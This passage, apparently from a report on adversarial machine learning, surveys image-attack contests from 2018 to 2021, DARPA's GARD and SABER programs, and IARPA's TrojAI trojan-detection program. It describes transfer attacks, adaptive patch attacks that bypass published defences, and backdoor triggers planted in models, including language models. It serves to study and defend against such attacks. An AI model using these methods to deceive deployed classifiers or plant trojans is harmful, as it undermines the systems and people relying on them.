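Because of this difference, many images from the six attacks that failed as hidden manipulations might still have been valid entries in the bird-or-bicycle contest, where only the model had to be deceived. *SCOOTER* also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for people in the first round of judging. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the six attacks, so people would still have been needed to judge any attack it did not flag.

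## Image attack contests run with industry since 2018

The bird-or-bicycle contest depended on human judges and apparently never opened, but the 2017 format could run on software alone and soon had new hosts. In May 2018, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Dawn Song of Berkeley launched the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) with GeekPwn, a hacking contest that held its finals in Shanghai. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, then backed contests on Tianchi, its platform for data science competitions.

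### CAAD 2018

CAAD kept the three tracks of the 2017 contest, and attackers again had no access to the defences. An attack could now change each colour value by up to 32 levels, twice the largest limit of 2017, and entrants knew this limit in advance. Attacks had one second per image instead of five, though on a faster graphics processor. According to GeekPwn (2018), nearly a hundred teams competed for $100,000 in prizes.

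The organizers also scored defences more strictly. An image counted only if the defence classified it correctly under all 48 submitted attacks. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), the winning team's paper, calls this rule "all-or-nothing". The winners, from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University, scored 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. By the same rule, the winning defence of 2017 scored 13.4% against three of that year's five best attacks. The new winners used adversarial training and filtered noise out of the network's internal features, whereas the 2017 winners had filtered the image itself.

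Yash Sharma, Tien-Dung Le and Moustafa Alzantot won both attack tracks and came third in defence with entries they describe in *CAAD 2018*. The 2017 entrants had published their code, so the team began with TsAIL's momentum attack, which they cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit. This version placed seventh in a development round.

For the untargeted track, the team switched to the attack network that had come fourth in 2017. All the heavy computation happens in training, before the contest, so the time limit hardly matters. The team appears to have reused an existing network trained for changes of up to 16 levels, and it doubled the changes the network produced.

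The team had no such network available for targeted attacks, so it modified the momentum attack. It tried adding the random resizing and padding that Xie and colleagues had used to improve transfer, and blurring the gradient with a Gaussian filter so that neighbouring pixels change together. The table shows how often each attack fooled the two best defences of 2017 on the 1,000 development images.

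| Attack | Guided denoiser (1st in 2017) | Random resizing and padding (2nd in 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, momentum | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Untargeted, trained network | 100% | 99.9% |
| Targeted, momentum | 0% | 0.05% |
| Targeted, momentum with random resizing | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| Targeted, momentum with blurred gradient | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| Targeted, momentum with both | 62.0% | 58.4% |

All the targeted attacks in the table took ten steps. Without blurring, random resizing needed at least 100 steps to transfer well, far more than the time limit allowed. In 2017 TsAIL had given up on targeted transfer to unknown models, but a year later a one-line change to the gradient made it work much of the time. The team could not explain why blurring helped so much. The results somewhat overstate the attacks' strength, because both of these defences contain public models that the team attacked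 directly.

The team based its defence on the contest rule that no value could change by more than 32 levels. It kept only the two most significant bits of each value, which leaves four possible levels, 64 apart, and expected this to remove the perturbation. But a value of 120 rounds down to 64, and if an attacker first raises it to 130, it rounds down to 128. A full shift of 32 levels pushes roughly half of all values into a neighbouring band, and the team's own untargeted attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 2.0%.

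Adding random noise raised accuracy against the attack to 23.8%. The attack usually made classifiers label images as "jigsaw puzzle", so the team changed its defence to output the second most likely class whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first. This raised accuracy to 42.0%. The team acknowledges that the gain depended on knowing exactly which attack it would face. The change helped in a contest where that attack was sure to be among the 48, but it would not help against an attacker who steered images towards any other class.

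### The live contests

GeekPwn also ran CAAD as a live capture-the-flag contest, in which teams of hackers attack each other's systems. The first took place in August 2018 at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, with six teams, according to KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018). Each team received an image it had not seen before and had to make another team's classifier mistake it for a class the judges chose. Alibaba Cloud's *Against the sample attack and defense Tsinghua University TSAIL team again won* (2018) reports that attackers could neither inspect nor query their opponents' models. TsAIL won with a momentum-based attack on several common networks at once.

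This was the hardest task from the online contest, a targeted attack on an unknown model, but with one image and one opponent at a time. Teams could watch the result and adjust their attacks by hand, which online entrants could not do because they submitted finished programs. With so few images, luck affected the ranking much more.

The Shanghai event in October added a commercial target, Amazon's celebrity recognition service. The iyswim team, whose members Cihang Xie and Yuxin Wu had also worked on the winning online defence, made the service identify the show's host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. According to GeekPwn, this won the team the championship. The attack showed that adversarial examples could fool a deployed face recognition service, but GeekPwn's account does not include the number of attempts or a measure of how visible the changes were.

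### Alibaba's product photographs

The IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge used the same three tasks as CAAD on different images. IJCAI, a major AI conference, scheduled the contest's session for August 2019 in Macao. Alibaba planned to release 110,000 photographs of products in 110 categories and described the contest as the first of its kind based on e-commerce images. The lead organizer, Yuan He, worked on automated content moderation in Alibaba's security department, so the contest was relevant to the company's business. The proposal did not specify a scoring formula or a limit on how much entrants could change the images.

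Alibaba went back to standard research datasets for the 2021 contests at CVPR, a computer vision conference. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) advertised a contest on attacks and defences "against real-world systems". The targets in both of its tracks were image classifiers trained on public datasets.

### White-box attacks on published defences

Tsinghua University's TSAIL group and Alibaba's security department ran the first track in order to find better ways of measuring robustness. Entrants wrote attack programs that could compute gradients through the target models (Dong, Fu et al., 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*). Perturbations were held to the usual L-infinity ε of 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. All the targets were adversarially trained networks, partly because these are deterministic and have usable gradients.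 RobustBench restricts its entries for similar reasons.

The first stage used 15 published defences. The best 100 teams advanced to a second set of 15, which the organizers kept secret so that nobody could tune an attack to them. The best 20 teams were then scored on the same secret models with ten times as many images. The score was the average error rate over all the defences, the same measure used to rank untargeted attacks in 2017. Errors that a defence would have made without an attack also counted, so an attack that did nothing would have scored well above zero.

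More than 1,600 teams took part, but the organizers received only about 100 attacks that they considered high quality. The top six scores ranged from 50.887% to 51.104%. The third-placed team explained that the scores were so close because, on a typical defence, about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the teams were competing over the remaining tenth.

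The contest was therefore largely about how to divide gradient computations among images. An attack could compute at most 100 gradients per image on average, so if it immediately skipped the 40% of images on which it could not succeed, it could compute about 167 for each of the others. To identify those images, the third-placed team first attacked each image at twice the permitted perturbation limit and skipped it if that failed.

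The winners, three researchers from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, ranked images by their loss instead and dropped those with the lowest loss before each restart. They later published a refined version of their method, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, describe. Its other main idea concerns where each restart begins. An earlier method gives each class *c* a random weight *w*_c between −1 and 1, then moves the image a few steps in whatever direction most increases the weighted sum of the model's logits. The attack proper starts from there. Liu and colleagues found that the weights behind successful attacks were not evenly spread, and that each defence had its own pattern. After the first restart, their attack therefore computes for each class

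$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\right)$$

where *W* is the set of weight vectors that led to successful attacks. If κ is negative for an image's true class, the next restart draws that class's weight from between −0.5 and 0.1, so it will usually begin by lowering the true class's logit. It also picks one other class at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its κ. The rest stay random to keep the starting points varied.

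On some defences, the useful starting points first *raised* the true class's logit. Liu and colleagues suspect that these defences mask their gradients. In a separate test, biased starting points lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points on seven defences, but by more than two points on two others.

The finished attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 defences tested, though only by 0.1 points on average. The greater benefit was speed, since it needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its gradient computations. The small difference in accuracy is further evidence that AutoAttack's robustness estimates were already nearly accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues put the top five attacks into ARES-Bench, a public benchmark to which anyone can upload attacks or defences.

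### An unrestricted contest with a distance in its score

The second track imposed no norm limit. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, the organizers' report, wanted entrants to explore the large, visible changes that a real attacker might make. Entrants altered ImageNet photographs without access to the target models, which also padded and blurred each image before classifying it. The models changed after the first stage. Software scored the first two stages by multiplying three numbers:

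$$S = 100 \times S_{ASR} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID}, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(\mathrm{LPIPS}_{clip} - 0.2)}$$

*S*_ASR is the attack success rate. FID, which comes from research on image generators, compares the statistics of the set of altered images with those of the originals. LPIPS compares each altered image with its original using the internal features of a neural network, which matches human perception better than counting pixel differences. The organizers clipped LPIPS to between 0.2 and 0.7, so a value of 0.2 or less did not lower the score and a value of 0.7 or more reduced it to zero. An attack with a success rate of 80%, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score 80 × 0.949 × 0.894, or about 68.

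Chen and colleagues added LPIPS to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures that fooled the models. But LPIPS also penalized any large change to the original photograph, including changes that left the true class obvious.

In the final stage, twenty teams submitted programs, which the organizers ran on 5,000 private images. Five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise it scored a fifth of its average quality grade, on a five-point scale where five meant it looked basically the same as the original. The highest possible total was 5,000.

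The winner's own paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), counts 1,559 teams, while Chen and colleagues count around one hundred that submitted entries. The larger number probably includes teams that registered and never entered. These were the top five:

| Place | Team | Method | Largest change to a colour value | Second-stage machine score | Final human score |
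|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | Momentum attack with the smallest limit that works | 4 to 64 levels, depending on the image | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | Rescaling of the image's frequencies | No limit | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | Momentum attack with a penalty for visible changes | About 17 levels, from its step sizes | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| 4 | Advers | Gradients averaged over random transformations | 32 levels | 66.27 | 1,816 |
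| 5 | fangzheng00 | Gradient attack with random resizing and rotation | 16 levels | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Four of the five teams still used gradient attacks that spread changes over the whole image, and three of those set an explicit L-infinity limit. Their limits were often larger than the usual 8 levels, and AdvRandom's reached a quarter of the full range. Advers tried several kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on norm-bounded changes because these got a higher machine score. This is unusually direct evidence that the scoring led entrants back to norm-bounded attacks in a contest meant to move away from them.

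Some images are much easier to attack than others, so AdvRandom set a separate limit for each image. A single limit would have been too weak for some and needlessly visible on the rest. The team could not test its attacks on the target model, so it used eight models to build each attack and another eight to check it. It started with a limit of 4 levels and raised it until the checking models gave the true class a probability below 1%. AdvRandom's score and average quality grade of 2.85 imply that it fooled the target models on roughly 78% of the final images. Advers fooled them on 95.5%, but its score implies an average grade of only 1.9.

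GoodAdv, the only top-five team that worked without pixel limits, used a Fourier transform to split each image into fine detail and broad shapes. It mostly changed the fine detail, where people are less likely to notice, and applied the same change to all three colour channels to avoid obvious colour shifts. Its machine score ranked fourth among the five, but human judges ranked it second, within 5% of the winner.

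### What the sponsors got

The clearest benefits to Alibaba were code and recruits. According to *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, Tianchi's page for entrants to the unrestricted track, winners had to hand over their models and code, and the top 20 teams would get a fast track in the security department's campus recruitment. Chen and colleagues hoped that the contest would help build a more robust image classification service. They describe five attack algorithms and plans for a benchmark, but no defence or change to any Alibaba product. The company may have used the results without announcing it.

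The contests also did not test physical attacks, which seem the most natural kind for a shop. In CAAD's online tracks and both 2021 tracks, attackers only altered image files. *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) tested a physical attack outside any contest, on the product recognition of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its rival JD. The researchers photographed four products from five angles and four distances. Taobao recognized the unpatched products in all 80 photographs and JD in 95%. With printed patches stuck on the products, the services misidentified milk as decorations and a plastic cup as aluminium foil.

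## DARPA's GARD program, 2019 to 2024

The image contests lasted a few months each and dealt almost entirely with image files. In February 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year program on defences that would also cover printed patches, speech, video and poisoned training data. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who started it, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that existing defences handled only the attacks their designers had in mind, and that GARD would look for broader defences. She left before the work began, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor from Colorado State University, took over.

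### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, described adversarial training as promising but limited, because attacks outside the chosen norm still get through. DARPA therefore would not fund work aimed solely at specific attacks and asked for defences against whole classes of threat.

DARPA wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, general defences, and realistic tests to compare them. One technical area covered theory and defences, and another covered building a testbed. No organization could hold contracts in both, so nobody would evaluate their own defences. A separate government evaluator would devise the tests.

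Each team building defences had to protect image models and either audio or video models. The tests were to grow harder over three phases, moving from one sensor to several of the same kind, then to different kinds combined, such as video with sound. Each phase would include at least one physical test. DARPA excluded military systems and datasets, ordinary cybersecurity, and methods that only detect attacks.

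DARPA also told the teams not to develop new attacks. It planned to test defences with published attacks, which the testbed's builders could adapt. This was a weaker test than an open contest, although the evaluators' later plans included adaptive attacks on most defences.

### Two ratios and their targets

DARPA set its numerical targets with two ratios, the defense figure of merit (DFOM) and the defense improvement over baseline defense (DIBD):

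$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M - P}{N - P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M - P}{B - P}$$

*N* is the undefended model's accuracy without an attack, and *P* is its accuracy under attack. *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and *B* is the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as Mądry's adversarial training. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, the existing defence raises it to 34%, and the new one raises it to 58%. The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.6. It recovers twice as much as the existing defence, so its DIBD is 2.

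| Input | Phase 1, DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2, DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3, DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The final targets were very ambitious. A DFOM of 0.95 means that an attack barely reduces accuracy. The DIBD target of 100 could be met only if the existing defence recovered almost none of the accuracy lost to an attack. If it recovered 10%, a new defence that recovered all the lost accuracy would score only 10.

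Neither ratio measures how much a defence reduces a model's accuracy when there is no attack. DARPA said it would consider the results alongside other measures, including computing time, energy use and false alarms.

### The teams

In a 2023 interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said GARD had 15 partners, with universities developing most of the defence algorithms and companies doing most of the testing. Intel announced in April 2020 that it would lead a team with Georgia Tech. DARPA's summary of the program, *GARD*, credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the testbed and the tools around it.

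### Armory's scenarios

The testbed, called Armory, is software that runs a model, an attack and a defence together and records the results. It organizes tests as scenarios, each describing a system, its attacker and what the attacker may change. Armory's *Scenarios* covers satellite images, video, speech, speaker identification, simulated driving and poisoned training data, with CIFAR-10 and MNIST as "academic" additions.

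The scenarios for satellite scenes, video and traffic signs assume that a person at most monitors the system passively, so an attacker may make visible changes that do not look suspicious at a quick glance. In the satellite scene scenario, a patch may cover up to 25% of the image, but the same patch must work on every image because an attacker could not redesign a physical patch for each photograph. The patch must cover less than 15% of the image in the scenario that combines radar and optical satellite images, and be smaller than 100 by 100 pixels in the scenario for detecting objects in satellite photographs.

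For speech recognition, the attacker's noise has to be at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech, so it carries at most a hundredth of the power. At that limit, an attack based on projected gradient descent raised the share of wrong words from 10% to 46%. With the baseline defence, which compressed the recordings as MP3 files, the share was slightly higher, at 53%.

Compression was the baseline defence in most of the scenarios. The table gives results from Armory's documentation. The first five rows show accuracy, and the last shows mean average precision (mAP), which scores a detector from 0% to 100% on how many objects it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

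| Task | What the attacker changed | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | A faint pattern over the whole image | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Satellite scenes | A patch of up to 25% of the image | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Actions in video | Colour values, by about one level in 255 | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Actions in video | A patch covering 10% of the picture | 92% | 2% | 1% |
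| Radar and optical images | A patch covering 5% of one sensor's image | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Objects in satellite photographs | A patch of 100 by 100 pixels | 28% | 8% | 9% |

Compression helped considerably against small changes spread over the input but hardly at all against patches, so testing it only on small pixel changes would have made it look like a decent defence. Even its protection against small changes was fragile. Accuracy with compression dropped from 81% to 23% when the attacker could change the video's colour values by about four levels. In the satellite scene tests, the attacker had also built the changes on the undefended model, without accounting for compression.

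The driving scenarios use the simulator CARLA. Each scene contains a blank green panel, and Armory draws the attacker's patch onto it with the scene's lighting, so that it looks roughly like a printed poster. The attacker therefore faces some of the difficulties of the physical world, while researchers can repeat a test exactly. According to Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, in a test on only 20 images, a patch seen from overhead cut an undefended detector's mAP from 0.65 to 0.05 and raised the number of non-existent objects it reported per image from three to 56.

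In the poisoning scenario, a company trains a traffic sign classifier on data from untrustworthy suppliers. The attacker adds a trigger to between 1% and 30% of the training images of one class and relabels them as another class. In a subtler version, the attacker alters the pixel values of images in the target class by up to 16 levels, then adds the trigger and leaves the labels correct. The defender has the training data and can try to filter it, unlike the defender in IARPA's TrojAI program, who has to judge a finished model. Armory also measures whether a filter removes legitimate but unusual images along with the poisoned ones.

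### A defence that cost more than the attack

Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives results for software that follows several objects through a video. The main score, HOTA, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well the tracker finds objects (detection) with how well it recognizes the same object from one frame to the next (association). The tests used 20 simulated videos.

| Attack | Defence | Detection | Association | HOTA |
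|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Robust DPatch | None | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| None | JPEG compression | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Robust DPatch | JPEG compression | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial Patch | None | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A patch made with a method called Robust DPatch lowered HOTA by 0.07. JPEG compression, the defence, lowered it by 0.13 with no attack. Compression also did not weaken the patch, which lowered the score on compressed videos by another 0.08. HOTA would therefore be lower with the defence than without it, even if every video were attacked.

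Putting these numbers into DARPA's ratio gives a DFOM of (0.34 − 0.48) / (0.55 − 0.48), or −2, against a first-phase target of 0.3. The second ratio, DIBD, makes sense only when the existing defence raises the attacked score. If JPEG compression is the existing defence, *B* is lower than *P* and the denominator is negative. A new defence that raised the attacked score to 0.52 would then have a DIBD of about −0.3, while one that lowered it to 0.20 would have a DIBD of 2 and appear to beat the first phase's target.

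The last row of the table shows a stronger attack, Adversarial Patch, which lowered detection from 0.49 to 0.18. Armory has no result for this attack with JPEG compression, because the attack requires gradients and this version of the compression has no usable derivative. The evaluators did not use the workaround from the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, so they tested the defence only against the weaker attack, and even 0.34 is probably too high.

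### Shared tools and data

At the end of 2021, DARPA (2021) publicly released Armory and three other resources. One was APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches in natural surroundings. Each of its 60 patches was designed to make an object detector report one of ten kinds of everyday object where there was only the patch.

APRICOT's patches are already printed and photographed, so it tests a defence under real lighting, distance and camera angles, but the attacker cannot adapt the patches to the defence. Armory's DAPRICOT scenario lets the attacker adapt by using photographs of green panels, taken at three distances, three heights and three angles in each of 15 scenes. The attacker designs a patch, and the software draws it onto the panel in the photograph. One attack made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG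 compression. Robust DPatch succeeded 56% of the time without compression and 61% with it.

The second resource, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is a Python library of attacks and defences. It predates GARD, and GARD researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it. It covers evasion and poisoning, as well as attacks that copy a model or reveal information about its training data. Armory takes most of its attacks from ART. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory was for people who test them, often after buying them. He argued that if all developers used the same interface, they could install a new defence as soon as somebody had written it.

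Google Research contributed a set of deliberately weak defences for self-study. Each uses an idea that people commonly try and is known to be broken. Researchers practise by attacking them, which DARPA hoped would stop them from making the same mistakes when testing their own work. This was a sensible thing to teach, because outsiders had often broken defences that passed their authors' tests, but it is hard to say how many people learned from it.

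### What became of the defences?

Results for the defences themselves are much harder to find. DARPA's summary lists the testbed, the toolbox, APRICOT and the self-study material, but no defences and no scores against the 2019 targets. Some of the research appears in papers that acknowledge GARD's support, and part of it stayed with adversarial training, the method DARPA had called limited. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) concerns the accuracy lost through this method, and *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) describes an attempt to make it work against more kinds of attack. GARD also supported *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which is about attacks, so the ban on developing them seems not to have been absolute.

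Draper said that researchers had become better at defending and testing systems but still lacked a deep understanding of the threats and their limits. He contrasted this with encryption, where people can say how much security a longer key adds. He also did not expect anyone to find a single defence that would work forever.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physically realizable attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The article does not identify the defences or give any test results.

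A benchmark published the following year, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 published defences using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Nine of the defences try to find or remove patches and offer no guarantee. The table shows some of their average precision scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for detecting people who use a patch to try to hide. The patches in these tests targeted the detector and did not account for the defence.

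| Defence | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The best defences more than doubled the average score, which is progress against patches made without taking the defence into account. The lowest scores were much worse, as in the 2017 contest, and Zmask gave almost no protection in its worst case.

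Zheng and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks and found that these could "substantially bypass existing defenses". SAC, which cuts out the part of the image it identifies as a patch, was easy to bypass. LGS, which looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, was also easy to bypass because an attacker can make the patch smoother. PAD resisted the attacks well, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. On photographs of printed patches, it also mistook people for patches and did worse than many other defences.

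Zheng and colleagues say PAD resists attack because it contains a large, complex model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. They say another defence, DIFFender, held up better than NutNet because of its randomness. Both explanations warrant caution, since several defences that had looked robust for such reasons failed against better attacks. The paper's explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. These two look for features that a patch needs to work, so hiding those features makes the patch less effective. But both were among the weaker defences in the ordinary tests.

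The other two defences in the benchmark, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. A mathematical proof rules out successful attacks, including adaptive ones, under stated conditions such as a maximum number and size of patches. With one patch in the image, they raised a detector's score from 32.2 to 68.5 and 69.2. NutNet, which is not certified, reached 87.4 in the same test. ObjectSeeker becomes exponentially slower as the number of patches grows, because it checks every possible position.

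Turek's statement and the benchmark are compatible, because a defence can be the best available and still fail against someone who studies it. Zheng and colleagues do not say who funded the defences they tested, so their results cannot show how GARD's own would have done. The results do show that the problem DARPA described in 2019 had not gone away. When Zheng and colleagues attacked a detector protected by SAC with a kind of patch that SAC had not been trained on, it scored 4.2. After they retrained SAC on a wider variety of patches, still without that kind, the score rose to 71.3. The original defence had been nearly useless against a kind of patch missing from its training data, whereas GARD had set out to guarantee robustness against whole classes of attack.

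### After GARD

DARPA gave some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading the use of AI, which can adapt them for military systems. Turek did not say which ones. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Draper expected IBM to keep developing ART and Two Six to keep developing Armory.

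DARPA's next program in this field covers the military systems that GARD left out. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the agency complained that earlier research usually gave attackers the model's weights and complete control over its input. DARPA considers the success rates from such tests an upper bound on what an enemy could do in the field. SABER funds attackers rather than defences. A red team, which plays the enemy, will try to disrupt a self-driving ground vehicle in one exercise and a drone in another, without being given passwords or weights in advance. The team may combine patches with hacking and radio interference, provided that the attack works through the AI.

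Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer in charge of SABER, had co-written Shipp, Clouse and colleagues' *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), which made a similar complaint that researchers protected the model and neglected the rest of the system. In slides for bidders with the same title as the call, Bastian (2025) gave the formula for the red team's effectiveness:

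$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle or drone keeps under attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to 1. The goal is to raise *R* by 40% between the first and last experiments of each nine-month exercise. The red team could do this without causing any more damage. If *P*, *T* and *C* all start at 0.6 with equal weights, *R* is about 1.67. Halving *T* and *C* raises it to 2.5, a gain of 50%, even though *P* is unchanged. It is useful to know that an enemy's AI can be attacked faster and at lower cost, but a rising score does not necessarily mean that the AI is more vulnerable.

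SABER is due to run for 24 months. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques and tools for it, and more contracts may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months run from about that date, the program will end in early 2028.

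## How IARPA's TrojAI program tested for trojans

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented its TrojAI program to possible bidders in February 2019, the same month DARPA announced GARD. IARPA wanted software that could inspect a trained neural network and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. The defender would have only the model and perhaps a few ordinary inputs.

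### A buyer with a finished model

The *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI*, a call for proposals that the U.S. Army Research Office issued with IARPA in May 2019, explains how a buyer could receive a model containing a trojan. Developers train on crowdsourced datasets that can contain a billion items, too many for anyone to check. They often adapt a public model, and a trojan in that model can survive the adaptation. The buyer also depends on a vendor or online repository that may be malicious, hacked or careless, and someone could alter the model in storage or during delivery.

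Ordinary tests would miss a trojan because they are unlikely to include the trigger. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A trojan could make it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

The buyer has the model's weights and code, so TrojAI's detectors had white-box access. But the Army Research Office barred them from using training data or logs, comparing the model with a trusted copy, assuming a particular method of inserting trojans, or asking a person for a verdict. They also could not try every possible trigger, and the evaluators planned to make the set of possible triggers too large for that. As in GARD, the teams were not to invent new attacks.

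### Who took part, and when

The Army Research Office planned a two-year program, and work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of models and included repair, which means removing a trojan from a model the owner wants to keep. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that discarding an expensive model is often impractical. The last test round dates from December 2024 and the report from January 2026.

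Four organizations led the teams that built detectors: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the government contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Universities did much of the work under them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the evaluation, with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

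The Army Research Office wanted the teams to cooperate by holding weekly calls, publishing code and moving from one stage to the next together. But a public leaderboard listed each team's scores, and Reese and colleagues describe the rounds as competitive. Outsiders could also enter, though fewer did than the organizers had hoped.

### From trained models to a score

A contest on trojans needs test models, each of which has to be trained. The evaluators used 19,264 models in the rounds, roughly half of them with trojans, and trained another 28,235 that they left out. Some of those were spares and others had missed the standards for accuracy or attack success, according to *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, NIST's catalogue entry for the unused models.

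For most rounds the evaluators split the models into three sets. They published the training set, with labels, so that teams could build detectors. They kept the test set secret and used it for the leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, and the evaluators used a third set, the holdout, to check whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

Each team uploaded its detector as a container, a single file holding the detector and all the software it needs. NIST's server checked for new uploads every ten minutes, ran each one on a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the scores. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams instead, but researchers could then have found trojans by hand, and TrojAI's goal was an automatic tool. An official entry also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models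 so that it would remain usable after the contest.

The first-stage plan gave detectors 24 hours to test 100 models, or about 15 minutes each. They had to judge each model separately, without using anything learned from the others.

### Twenty-seven rounds

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after a trial round. The model counts below come from the final report.

| Kind of model | Dates | Rounds | Models |
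|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 to June 2024 | 6 | 6,790 |
| Text: sentiment, names, question answering, summaries | March 2021 to August 2023 | 6 | 6,882 |
| Object detection | July 2022 to February 2023 | 2 | 918 |
| Cybersecurity: PDF and Android malware, network traffic and others | December 2022 to December 2024 | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 to October 2024 | 4 | 1,912 |
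| Large language models | April to October 2024 | 3 | 194 |

Of the 27 rounds, 25 tested detection and two tested repair, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The language models made up 1% of the program's models but a quarter of its 3.3 terabytes of weights.

The training sets shrank over time. The first round supplied 1,000 labelled models. For the April 2024 language-model round, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* provides two training models, both with trojans, and refers teams to a public repository for clean ones, though Reese and colleagues count 12. Smaller training sets made the test more realistic, since a real buyer is unlikely to have a thousand labelled models similar to the one they bought. NIST also cautioned that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality.

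### Triggers

In the first image rounds, the trigger was a coloured polygon. The evaluators pasted an artificial traffic sign onto a street scene, added the polygon to the sign and changed the image's label. The plan for the first stage allowed polygons of up to 12 sides covering between 2% and 25% of the object. The trigger made the model assign images of every class to the same wrong class.

Later triggers were conditional. Some worked only on one class of sign, only at one place in the image or only in one colour, and a single model could contain up to four triggers. To teach a model the condition, the evaluators also trained it on correctly labelled images of other classes with the patch added. The model therefore behaves normally when a detector tests the patch on the wrong class.

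Image filters were the other main visual trigger. The evaluators tinted the whole picture, in sepia for example, and trained the model to misclassify the result. They did this deliberately to make trigger inversion harder, since many inversion methods search for a compact patch. In object detection, a trigger could make the model miss an object, report one that did not exist, or give an object the wrong location or label. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

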